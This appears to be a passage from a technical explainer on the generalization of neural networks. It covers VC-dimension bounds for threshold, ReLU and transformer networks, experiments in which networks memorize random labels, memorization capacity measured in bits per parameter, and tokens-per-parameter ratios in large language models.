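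A problem with n = 10d is not overparameterized under the arbitrary-fitting definition or the VC comparison, nor under the parameter count if the number of parameters is close to d. Under the non-learnability definition, the answer depends on α, the error rate a user can accept, so two users may reach different answers for the same class and training set. If α is 0.25, n = 10d is enough, at least for collections in which all the pictures of a shattered set are equally common. If α is 0.01 and the collection contains the skewed distributions, n = 10d is too few and the problem is overparameterized.

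## How does the capacity of a deep network compare with its training set?

The VC comparison requires d, the VC dimension of the network. For linear rules, d equals the number of parameters. For networks with several layers, d can far exceed the number of parameters, and theorists have worked out by how much in terms of W, the number of weights (including thresholds), and L, the number of layers.

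### Networks of threshold units

The early results concern networks of linear threshold units. Each unit is a linear rule like the one on 784 pixels, and each layer's yes-or-no outputs are the inputs to the next. *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1989) showed that such a network with N units and W weights has a VC dimension below 2W·log₂(eN).

The proof bounds, unit by unit, the number of ways the network can label a fixed set of m pictures. A unit with k inputs has VC dimension k + 1, so by the Sauer–Shelah lemma it can label the m pictures in at most (em/(k+1))^(k+1) ways. Once the outputs of the earlier units are fixed, the next unit receives fixed inputs, so the same limit applies to it. The number of labelings that the whole network can produce is therefore at most the product of these limits, which is at most (Nem/W)^W. A network that shatters the m pictures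 must produce all 2^m labelings. At m = 2W·log₂(eN), the product is smaller than 2^m, so the network cannot shatter a set of this size.

From this bound they derived a sample size. Suppose a network gets at least a share 1 − ε/2 of its n training examples right, and

n ≥ (32W/ε)·ln(32N/ε).

A network that fits enough training examples will almost certainly get at least a share 1 − ε of new examples right. For a network with 10,000 weights, 100 units and ε = 0.1, Baum and Haussler's formula gives 33 million as enough. They thought its constant of 32 was far too high and that its logarithm might be unnecessary in practice. Without the constant and the logarithm, the formula becomes W/ε, where W is the number of weights. That is ten examples per weight for 90% accuracy, or 100,000 examples for the same network. The engineer Bernard Widrow had already suggested this rule of thumb, and Baum and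 Haussler wrote that it seemed to work fairly well. They also proved a partial converse, that for fully connected networks with one hidden layer, any learning algorithm that uses fewer than the order of W/ε examples fails on some distributions.

Engineers of the time often didn't know how complicated the rule was, so they chose a network larger than they needed and then tried to set as many weights as possible to zero. Baum and Haussler showed that this reduces the number of examples the theory requires, because W in the sample size then counts only the remaining weights, and the size of the original network enters only through the logarithm.

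Many researchers suspected that the factor log N in the VC bound was an artifact of the proof, because a single unit contributes only its own number of weights and it was hard to see how a network could have more capacity than the sum of its units. Maass (1994), in *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension*, disproved this. For any k that is a power of two, he built a three-layer network with at most 17k² connections that shatters a set of k²·log₂k inputs. For k = 1,024, the network has at most 17.8 million connections and shatters a set of 10.5 million inputs.

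Maass treated the weights as a program and asked how many of their bits can influence the labels. His network has about 8k² adjustable weights, each a whole number from 1 to k, which takes log₂k bits to write down. The wiring turns every eight of these bits into one freely chosen label. A larger network can use larger numbers, so the number of labels per weight grows with the logarithm of the network's size. Together with the upper bound, this shows that the largest possible VC dimension of a threshold network is of order W·log W.

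### Why depth adds capacity

Most modern image classifiers use ReLUs instead of threshold units, and their capacity also depends on depth. Let d(W, L) be the largest VC dimension of any network with W weights and L layers whose units are piecewise linear, as ReLUs are. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that there are constants c and C such that

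c·WL·log(W/L) ≤ d(W, L) ≤ C·WL·log W.

The upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant factor unless L is almost as large as W. Previously, the best lower bounds were of order WL and W·log W, and the best upper bounds were of order W² and WL·log W + WL².

The upper bound again comes from counting the labelings of m fixed pictures, but now with the weights as variables. The main tool is a lemma that goes back to Hugh Warren (1968). If m polynomials of degree D share w variables, and w is at most m, their signs can form at most 2(2emD/w)^w different patterns.

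In the first layer, the input to a unit on a given picture is a linear function of the weights, and its sign decides whether the ReLU is on (passing on its input) or off (outputting zero). The lemma limits the number of on-off patterns the layer can produce on the m pictures, and these patterns divide the space of weight settings into regions. Within one region the pattern is fixed, so the input to a second-layer unit on each picture is a polynomial of degree 2 in the weights. The signs of these polynomials divide each region into smaller regions, the lemma limits how many, and the same step repeats through the layers. In each of the final regions, the network's output on each picture is a polynomial of degree at most L in the weights, and its sign is the label. The lemma then limits the number of labelings within each region, and multiplying the limits from all the steps gives a limit on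 the number of labelings the whole network can produce.

The factor L appears because first-layer weights are variables in the polynomials of every later layer. At layer i, the exponent in the lemma is the number of weights in layers 1 to i, and these exponents sum to at most WL. A threshold unit outputs one of only two values, and its output is constant within a region. With threshold units, each later layer's polynomials therefore depend only on that layer's own weights, so each weight is counted once and the factor L disappears.

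Weights near the input add more to the bound than weights near the output. Bartlett and colleagues measure this with an effective depth, the average number of layers from a weight to the output, counting the weight's own layer. Their upper bound still holds when the effective depth replaces L.

### Storing labels in the digits of a weight

Proving the lower bound requires a network that shatters a large set. Let each input be a pair of numbers, j and i, where j selects one of s stored weights and i selects one of that weight's t binary digits, giving s·t inputs. Changing only the stored weights can produce any labeling, because the t labels for each j can be stored as the binary digits of the jth weight. For example, the labels "cat", "no cat", "cat" become 0.101 in binary, or 0.625.

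The first layer selects the jth weight, and the remaining layers extract its binary digits. If the weight is 0.625, the first digit is 1 because 0.625 is at least one half. Doubling the weight and subtracting that digit leaves 0.25, which is below one half, so the second digit is 0. Doubling again gives 0.5, so the third digit is 1. Each digit takes a fixed number of layers, so L layers can extract on the order of L digits. If most of the W weights are used for storage, the network can shatter on the order of WL inputs.

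A 1998 proof obtained the bound WL this way. To gain the logarithm, Bartlett and colleagues read r digits per round by testing which of 2^r equal intervals the number lies in. This takes roughly r·2^r weights per round, which is few enough if r is about half of log₂(W/L). They also proved that the method can't be improved further, because no piecewise-linear network with W weights and L layers can read the last digit of a number with more than the order of L·log(W/L) digits.

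Their theorem gives exact counts. With k rounds, the network has 3 + 5k layers, t = kr, and

2 + s + 4t + k((11 + r)·2^r + 2r + 2)

weights. Take k = 9, r = 13 and a budget of 25 million weights. The network has 48 layers, keeps 23.2 million weights for storage and puts 117 labels in each, so it shatters 2.7 billion inputs.

### Finite precision

A network like this could not run in ordinary computer arithmetic. Each stored weight needs 117 bits, while a standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits. The network also uses ReLUs to approximate sharp yes-or-no tests with steep ramps, whose slopes reach 2^119 in this example.

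Precision sets a limit of its own. If a computer stores each of the W weights in b bits, there are at most 2^(bW) settings of the weights and at most that many functions in H. Since d is at most log₂|H|,

d ≤ bW.

For any architecture, a network's VC dimension is at most the total number of bits in its weights. A network with 25 million 32-bit weights therefore has a VC dimension of at most 800 million, less than a third of what the construction above achieves with exact numbers. Maass's network needs only whole numbers of modest size, so it can shatter 10.5 million inputs without unrealistic precision.

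### Transformers

The ReLU bounds don't cover transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer takes a sequence of T tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its attention layers compute a score for each pair of positions, turn the scores into proportions with the softmax function, and output a weighted average for each position. The ReLU bounds rely on Warren's lemma, which applies only to polynomials, but softmax exponentiates the scores.

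One way around this is to change the network slightly. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, studied hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position. The sign of a polynomial determines which of two scores is higher, so the region count works again. They found an upper bound of order LW·log(TW) and a nearly matching lower bound of order LW·log(TW/L), both of which grow only logarithmically with the input length. The proof of the lower bound uses the input sequence as a lookup table of every labeling of about log₂T inputs, and a stored weight determines which entry the attention layer retrieves.

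Yang and colleagues point out that their method fails for softmax. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem about equations that contain exponentials to prove an upper bound of order T⁴ on the capacity of a softmax transformer of fixed size with input length T. The exponent is 4 because the network computes an exponential for each of the T² pairs of positions, and the bound grows with the square of the number of exponentials. The paper's best lower bound is of order T, so how the capacity grows with T remains open.

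The gap matters less on a real computer. At T = 1,000, T⁴ is a trillion, but a transformer with a million 16-bit weights can't shatter more than 16 million inputs. As Yang and colleagues note, transformers contain ordinary ReLU layers, so the largest VC dimension for a given W and L is at least of the same order as for ReLU networks.

### Two image classifiers

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten categories, has 50,000 training images. A small Inception-type network has about 1.65 million weights in about a dozen layers, or about 33 weights per CIFAR-10 training image. ImageNet's usual training set has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNet-50, a common network for ImageNet, has about 25 million weights in 50 layers, or about 20 per training image.

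The VC dimension d applies to yes-or-no questions, so suppose each network only classifies images as cat or not cat. With reliable labels, the required sample is of order d/ε. Setting the constant to one and ε to 0.1 gives ten images per unit of VC dimension. The table shows the required number of images for three values of d: one unit per weight, the limit for 32-bit weights, and the formula for ReLU networks with its constant also set to one and logarithms to base 2.

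| Assumed VC dimension | Inception-type network: d | Images needed | ResNet-50: d | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1.65 million | 16.5 million | 25 million | 250 million |
| 32W | 53 million | 530 million | 800 million | 8 billion |
| WL·log₂(W/L) | 340 million | 3.4 billion | 24 billion | 240 billion |
| Actual training set | | 50,000 | | 1.28 million |

Even the smallest of these requirements, Widrow's rule, is 330 times the size of the actual training set for the Inception-type network and about 195 times for ResNet-50. If the labels are unreliable, the required sample is of order d/ε², and every requirement in the table grows tenfold. With d = W, the worst-case generalization gap of order √(d/n) comes to 5.7 for the Inception-type network and 4.4 for ResNet-50, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing better than guessing,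 and Gastpar and colleagues note that the VC bound is always vacuous in the overparameterized setting.

With the constants set to one, d/ε overstates the number of examples that every learner needs under the worst distribution. In the construction with one common picture and many rare ones, that number is about 0.17·d/ε, which for d = W is still 2.9 million images for the Inception-type network and 43 million for ResNet-50. The number known to suffice for any rule with zero training error is much larger than d/ε. At this accuracy, the formula of Blumer and colleagues gives about 560 examples per unit of VC dimension, while the table uses ten.

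The estimates in the last row are too high for these two networks. They exceed the limit for 32-bit weights, and they use the full depth L instead of the effective depth. ResNet-50's effective depth is only about 11 because most of its weights are in the later layers. Using that depth would reduce its estimate from 24 billion to around 5 billion, which is still more than 32-bit weights allow.

A more serious problem is that the lower bounds describe specially constructed networks. They show that some network with 25 million weights and 50 layers has an enormous VC dimension, not that ResNet-50 does. Image classifiers use convolution, which applies the same few weights at every position in the image. The proof of the upper bound still works for such networks because it counts only the distinct weights as variables. However, the digit-reading network doesn't share weights this way, and none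 of these theorems gives a lower bound for ResNet-50. A network can have millions of weights and a small VC dimension, as the deep linear networks showed.

With the same constant and ε = 0.1, CIFAR-10's 50,000 images are enough only if d is at most 5,000, or one unit of VC dimension per 330 weights. ImageNet's are enough only if d is at most 128,000, or one unit per 195 weights. So both training sets would still be too small if the networks had only one unit per 100 weights.

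Fitting arbitrary labels also takes fairly few parameters. According to *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), a three-layer network can fit any n training points exactly with on the order of n + d parameters, where d is the number of input dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so that sum is about 53,000, and the Inception-type network has 31 times as many weights. This result again concerns a suitable architecture, so the direct test for a particular network is to train it on random labels. Networks of this type can fit random labels on all of CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with a VC dimension of 5,000.

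Engineers usually enlarge these training sets with flipped, shifted and cropped copies of the images. The copies are not independent draws from the distribution, so they don't count toward n in the VC guarantee.

### What researchers knew in the 1990s

The mismatch predates these networks. In 1995, the statistician Leo Breiman asked why heavily parameterized neural networks do not overfit their data. In 2023, Mingard, Rees and colleagues wrote in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* that how such flexible networks generalize had been an open question for decades, with no consensus on the answer.

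Peter Bartlett, who later worked on the ReLU bounds, gave a partial answer the year after Breiman's question. He observed in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* that networks often did well with considerably fewer training examples than weights, so the VC bounds seemed loose. His own bound used the magnitude of the weights instead of their number.

The VC dimension ignores how far a network's output is from the threshold. With a threshold of 0, outputs of 0.001 and 0.9 both count as "cat". Bartlett used the fat-shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions can produce every labeling with outputs at least some margin γ away from a reference value for each input. Small weights make this hard to do on many inputs, however many weights there are. Two-layer networks of unlimited size have infinite VC dimension, but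 if the total magnitude of the weights at each unit is limited, their fat-shattering dimension is finite for every γ.

The resulting guarantee compares the population loss with the share of training examples that the network gets wrong or gets right by less than γ. For networks with l layers of sigmoid units, which turn their input into a smoothly bounded output, let A be the limit on the total magnitude of the weights at each unit. The difference between the two quantities is then at most of order

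(cA)^(l(l+1)/2)·√((log k)/n),

up to logarithmic factors, where k is the number of inputs and c is a constant. W does not appear. The result gave a reason for two habits of practitioners, weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, and early stopping, which ends training before the weights have grown.

Bartlett's guarantee is consistent with the lower bounds based on shattered sets because it is useful only if training finds a network with small weights that fits most of the examples with a clear margin. Training won't find such a network when a large shattered set is labeled at random, so the guarantee depends on the data as well as the network.

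The number of examples required grows steeply with the number of layers l, like (cA)^(l(l+1)). With A = 2 and c = 1, this factor is 64 for two layers and about 10³³ for ten.

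## What did training networks on random labels show?

The VC formulas describe the most capable network of a given size, which may be unlike any network in use. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested ordinary image classifiers in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They gave every training image a random label, so that a picture of a dog might be labeled "airplane", and trained the networks as usual. Random labels contain no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorizing which image has which label.

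### CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained five networks on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They used the small Inception-type network, with and without batch normalization, a step that rescales each layer's values within every batch of images. They also used a small version of AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and two fully connected networks, in which each unit receives every output of the layer before it. They trained all five with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that batch. The settings were the same for true and random labels. The results below are for training without weight decay or altered copies of the images.

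| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception type | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception type, no batch normalization | 1.65 million | 100% | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
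| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

After training on random labels, the networks classified new images no better than chance, which is 10% accuracy for ten categories. The Inception-type network's generalization gap was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random labels.

Random labels did not slow training much. The loss took longer to start falling but then fell quickly. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, reported a slowdown of about a factor of three.

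In other runs, Zhang and colleagues kept the true labels and altered the images. They shuffled the pixels of every image with the same permutation, shuffled each image with a different one, or replaced the images with Gaussian noise. The Inception-type network still reached zero training error every time. It started to fit the noise images and the separately shuffled ones sooner than it did random labels, perhaps because such images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do. They plotted only the training loss for these runs, but test accuracy with Gaussian noise can't beat chance, because the images contain no information about their labels.

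"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" also reports experiments in which only some of the labels were randomized. If each label has a 50% chance of being replaced by a random one, about 45% of the labels end up wrong, since a random label is right one time in ten. The networks fitted the whole training set at every level of corruption, while the test error rose steadily to 90%, the error rate of random guessing. With moderate corruption, a network memorized the wrong labels and still learned enough from the right ones to classify new images better than chance.

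### ImageNet and regularization

Zhang and colleagues trained a larger network, Inception V3, on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. With random labels, the network's top prediction matched the label for 95.20% of the training images. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, close to the 0.1% expected by chance. They had not adjusted any training settings for the random labels. Specifying one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits, so the network had stored roughly 12 million bits of arbitrary information.

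Regularization, the techniques engineers use to discourage overfitting, might explain why networks generalize well. Zhang and colleagues tested weight decay, dropout (switching off randomly chosen units during training) and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). If regularization were the explanation, networks trained without it should generalize badly, and networks trained with it should fail to fit random labels.

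On CIFAR-10, removing random cropping and weight decay reduced the Inception-type network's test accuracy only from 89.05% to 85.75%. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where test accuracy was 77.84% with data augmentation, weight decay and dropout, 72.95% with augmentation alone, and 59.80% with none of the three, which is still about 600 times better than chance.

Regularization also did little to prevent memorization. Inception V3 still fitted 87.81% of the random ImageNet labels with weight decay, and 91.18% with weight decay and dropout. On CIFAR-10, the Inception-type network fitted 100% of the random labels with weight decay, and 99.28% after longer training on randomly flipped and rotated images. The small AlexNet, however, failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay.

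Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalization. Removing it lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 18 points, so it clearly matters in practice. But on CIFAR-10 the architecture mattered much more. The Inception-type network beat the best fully connected one by 33 points, even though both fitted the training set perfectly.

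### Two weights per example are enough

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + k weights can exactly fit any n target outputs on any n distinct points in k dimensions.

Call the points z₁, …, zₙ and the target outputs y₁, …, yₙ. The network has n hidden units and computes

c(z) = w₁·max(a·z − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ·max(a·z − bₙ, 0).

The n hidden units share the same k input weights, a, and each has its own threshold bⱼ and output weight wⱼ, for a total of 2n + k parameters.

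First choose a so that the positions xᵢ = a·zᵢ are all different. This is possible because two points share a position only if a is perpendicular to the difference between them, and finitely many such conditions can't rule out every direction. Then number the points in order of position and put one threshold just below each of them:

b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ.

Now hidden unit j outputs zero for every point before the jth, and a positive number for the jth point. The first point activates only the first unit, so we can choose w₁ to make the network output y₁. The second point activates the first two units. With w₁ fixed, we can choose w₂ to make the network output y₂ without changing its output at the first point. We choose the remaining weights in the same way, which gives the right output at every point.

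For example, suppose three points have positions 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the target outputs are 1, −1 and 1. The first point gives 0.5·w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2. The second gives 1.5·2 + 0.5·w₂ = −1, so w₂ = −8. The third gives 2.5·2 − 1.5·8 + 0.5·w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 16.

Zhang and colleagues cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 28 by 28 pixels with three colors, so each image has k = 2,352 values. A two-layer network with 102,352 weights can therefore fit any labels on the training set, and even the smallest network they trained had about twelve times as many. Only the experiments address whether SGD finds weights that fit the labels.

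### Why measures that ignore the labels fail

Suppose a theorem guarantees, for every distribution, that the generalization gap is very probably at most B, where B depends only on the hypothesis class and n. The random-label experiment then puts a floor under B:

1. Images with random labels are also independent draws from a distribution, so the guarantee covers them.
2. On that distribution, the Inception-type network had zero training error and an error of about 90% on new images. Unless the draw was a very unlucky one, B is at least about 0.9.
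3. B does not depend on the labels, so it has the same value when the labels are true.
4. With true labels, the guarantee therefore allows an error of about 90%, so it is vacuous. The network's actual error was 14%.

The same argument applies if B also depends on the images, the learning rate, the batch size or any other feature of training that is the same in both runs. SGD itself found the functions that fit the random labels, so we can't explain why it generalizes by saying that it reaches only a small, well-behaved part of the hypothesis class. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), a republication of the paper, turned this into a general test. If a proposed measure of generalization has the same value for true and random labels, it can't explain why a network generalizes with true labels but not with random ones.

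The VC dimension fails this test, and so does uniform stability, which measures the most that replacing one training example can change the learned function's loss on any input, for any training set. Networks that fit random labels are very unstable, because they predict an image's random label correctly if the image was in the training set but are wrong about 90% of the time if it was not.

The test does not rule out measures that depend on the labels or the trained network, such as the size of the final weights, because these can differ between the two runs. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that PAC-Bayes bounds, which depend on how simple the learned function is, pass the test.

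### How much one random labeling proves

To connect the experiment to the VC dimension, we can turn it into a yes-or-no problem by dividing the ten categories into two groups of five and asking only which group the network's answer is in. The random labels then amount to 50,000 fair coin tosses, and the Inception-type network matched all of them.

To shatter the training set, the network would have to be able to fit all 2^50,000 possible labelings, which no experiment can check. But fitting one random labeling is evidence about how many it can fit. If the network could fit fewer than 5% of them, it would have had less than a 5% chance of fitting one picked at random, so we can be 95% confident that it can fit at least 5%. If so, by the Sauer–Shelah lemma, its VC dimension is at least about 24,800. Under the rough formula d/ε with ε = 0.1, 50,000 examples are enough only for a VC dimension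 of up to 5,000.

Fitting random labels is strong evidence that the VC guarantee does not apply, but it doesn't prove that the network can fit every labeling. The network may be unable to represent some labelings, and SGD may be unable to find the right weights for others. A failed training run wouldn't prove that the network can't represent a labeling, because SGD might have missed weights that fit it.

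The experiment says more about Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class fits random labels on average. For labels σᵢ that are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the Rademacher complexity of H on n inputs is the average of

max over f in H of (1/n)·(σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)),

where f(x) is also +1 or −1. It equals 1 if the class can fit every labeling. Changing one label changes the maximum by at most 2/n, so a single random labeling is usually close to the average. With n = 50,000, one perfect fit implies a Rademacher complexity of at least 0.98 with 95% confidence. The standard bound adds this number to the training error, so it guarantees nothing.

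Estimating how well a network can fit random labels may not require training a separate network on them. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attaches an extra output module to a network that is learning the true labels, and trains only that module on random labels. Across image classifiers of different widths, the module's accuracy correlated strongly with that of a whole network trained on random labels.

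### Patterns before noise

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, examined whether a network that can memorize random labels also memorizes true ones, and found that it learns the two kinds of data differently. They trained a fully connected network 100 times from different starting weights, each time for a single epoch, or pass through the training set. With real data, the network consistently got some examples right and others wrong. When they replaced the images with noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. Some real examples therefore seem to fit simple patterns that the network learns almost immediately.

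Arpit and colleagues also mixed real and noisy data by replacing 20% to 80% of the labels or images. With noisy labels, accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then fell as it memorized the noise. The researchers measured the complexity of the learned function by counting the images the network would classify differently after a change too small for a person to notice. This count rose sharply as the network began to fit the noise.

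*Memorization in deep learning*, a 2024 survey, explains why networks learn patterns before they memorize random labels. Examples of the same class push the weights in similar directions, so their effects add up, while examples with random labels push in inconsistent directions and largely cancel out early in training.

Regularization can matter more than final training accuracy would indicate. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, in particular, greatly slowed memorization of random labels with little effect on accuracy with real ones. They concluded that capacity measures that ignore the data are unlikely to explain generalization.

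Later work found that networks in other settings also learn general patterns before they memorize their training data. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, derived separate time scales for learning useful features and for overfitting. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) reports that image generators first learn to produce new, high-quality images and only much later begin to reproduce their training data, and that the delay grows with the size of the training set. In the explanation that *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) gives for a simplified network, SGD moves quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply and slowly where it is nearly flat, and memorization takes place along the flat directions.

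Networks can also memorize their training examples before learning the general pattern. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers to divide numbers modulo a prime, and separately measured how long each model took to memorize random labels containing the same amount of information. Small models learned to divide before they could have memorized the answers. Larger models memorized faster, and above a certain size they fitted the training examples first and learned the general rule later, as in grokking.

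### Kernel methods and Gaussian processes

Kernel machines, like deep networks, can fit noise and still generalize well. A kernel machine predicts by taking a weighted sum of a new input's similarity to each training example. Belkin and colleagues trained kernel machines on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and speech sounds (TIMIT), using two measures of similarity. The Laplacian kernel has a sharp peak where the two inputs are identical, and the Gaussian kernel is smooth.

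| Epochs needed to fit the training set | MNIST | SVHN | TIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian kernel, true labels | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Laplacian kernel, random labels | 7 | 21 | 4 |
| Gaussian kernel, true labels | 20 | 46 | 7 |
| Gaussian kernel, random labels | 873 | 1,066 | 22 |

The Laplacian kernel fitted random labels almost as easily as ReLU networks do, while the Gaussian kernel often needed dozens of times more epochs than it did for true labels. Yet the two kernels had very similar test accuracy, so how easily a method fits noise is a poor guide to how well it generalizes. Both kernels were also robust to wrong labels. Even when Belkin and colleagues corrupted 80% of the labels, kernel machines that fitted all of them did much better than chance on new data.

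Wilson used a Gaussian process, a method that starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it with data, to repeat the CIFAR-10 experiment on partly corrupted labels. Like the neural networks, the Gaussian process fitted the training set perfectly, and its test accuracy fell gradually as the number of wrong labels grew. Even a polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise and still find simple patterns if training penalizes the higher powers more heavily. Wilson concluded that deep learning never required rethinking generalization.

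Wilson agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity can't explain the results, so this reply leaves the main inference intact. The dispute is over whether the results were surprising and whether existing theory already explained them. Zhang and colleagues had already found that kernel methods generalize well without regularization, with 1.2% error on MNIST.

### Capacity in bits per parameter

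Fitting random labels on the CIFAR-10 training set requires storing only about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per weight for the Inception-type network. This experiment therefore gives only a lower limit on what a network can memorize. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues looked for the upper limit by training language models on more and more random data until the models could store no more.

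The models used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had 1 to 8 layers and between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Each training sequence was 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying a random token takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704 bits. A model that has memorized part of a sequence assigns higher probabilities to the right tokens, and the number of bits it has stored can be calculated from those probabilities. For example, if it gives the right token a probability of 1/2, specifying that token takes only 1 bit, so the model has stored the other 10.

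As the training set grew, the total number of stored bits rose and then leveled off. Morris and colleagues took this plateau as the model's capacity. This capacity was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits each. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 35,700 sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

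This figure is a lower bound because SGD may not find the weights that store the most information. It also depends on the task and the training procedure. Song and Ye used a similar method with random labels and measured only 0.785 bits per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether capacity grows linearly with size. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", with up to 40,000 repetitions of each fact and carefully tuned settings. The number of facts a model could memorize grew exponentially with its width. They attribute the linear growth in earlier studies to short training and limited tuning.

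However, each entity in their data had its own parameters, and the number of entities grew with the number of facts, so the total number of parameters grew much faster than the width. Exponential growth also can't continue indefinitely in a network of fixed size, because the network can't store more bits than its weights contain.

Morris and colleagues then repeated their experiment with real text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Text has patterns, so they counted as memorized only the information that a larger model, trained on much more text, could not have predicted. Memorization rose with the size of the training set until it filled the model's capacity, and then declined. Loss on unseen text rose as the training set approached the model's capacity and fell rapidly once the training set exceeded it, a pattern known as double descent. They suggest that a model that can no longer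 store each example separately has to use patterns that many examples share.

The models were also given the first 32 tokens of a training sequence to see whether they could complete it. Models trained on very small sets completed every sequence, while those trained on large sets completed training sequences no more often than sequences they had never seen.

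## Are large language models overparameterized?

The image classifiers above have 20 to 33 parameters for every training image, but language models have more training examples than parameters. A language model learns by predicting the next token from the tokens before it, so each token can count as a labeled example, and developers now train on tens of trillions of tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, a little under 2 per parameter. Meta's Llama-3-8B (2024) has 8 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter.

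Some researchers conclude that almost no network in practical use is overparameterized any more. In their view, the largest models of about 2020 to 2022 came closest. They trace the belief that networks are overparameterized to early scaling research, which focused on the number of parameters and mostly ignored the amount of data. They argue that a model with thousands of examples per parameter is an ordinary statistical model, to which classical ideas about overfitting and regularization apply.

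This argument uses the number of parameters as the measure of flexibility and the number of tokens as the measure of data. It also applies only to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text, and not to the later stages that turn the model into an assistant. Whether a model counts as overparameterized depends on each of these choices.

### Tokens per parameter

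In 2022, DeepMind studied how to split a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more text. The best split used about 20 tokens per parameter, and most large models of the time were too big for their training sets (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). DeepMind's model Chinchilla has that ratio, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Developers have since used far more tokens per parameter, because small models are cheap to run.

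The research group Epoch AI reports in *Open-weight models* that the number of training tokens per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 among models whose weights anyone can download. It puts the ratio for models from around 2025 at about 400, or 20 times Chinchilla's. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 257 models in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* and found a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter for ordinary models with 1 to 10 billion parameters.

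The word "active" matters because many of the largest language models are now mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 384 experts in each layer and uses 6 for each token, plus a shared expert that processes every token. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for a given token (DeepSeek, 2026). A mixture of experts therefore has two ratios, one based on all its parameters and one based on only the active ones. The table takes both from Epoch AI, except in the last row, which uses DeepSeek's own figures.

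| Model | Year | Total parameters | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | 2022 | 176 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3-70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 214 | 214 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 15.5 | 484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 21 | 673 |

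DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 34 times as many tokens per active parameter as Chinchilla, but about the same number per total parameter. The active count determines how much computation each token takes. The total count is the relevant one for a learning guarantee, because every expert's weights affect the model's answers on some inputs and so contribute to the hypothesis class. With 6 of 384 experts in use for each token, each expert also trains on only 1 token in 64 on average, or about 520 billion of the 33 trillion.

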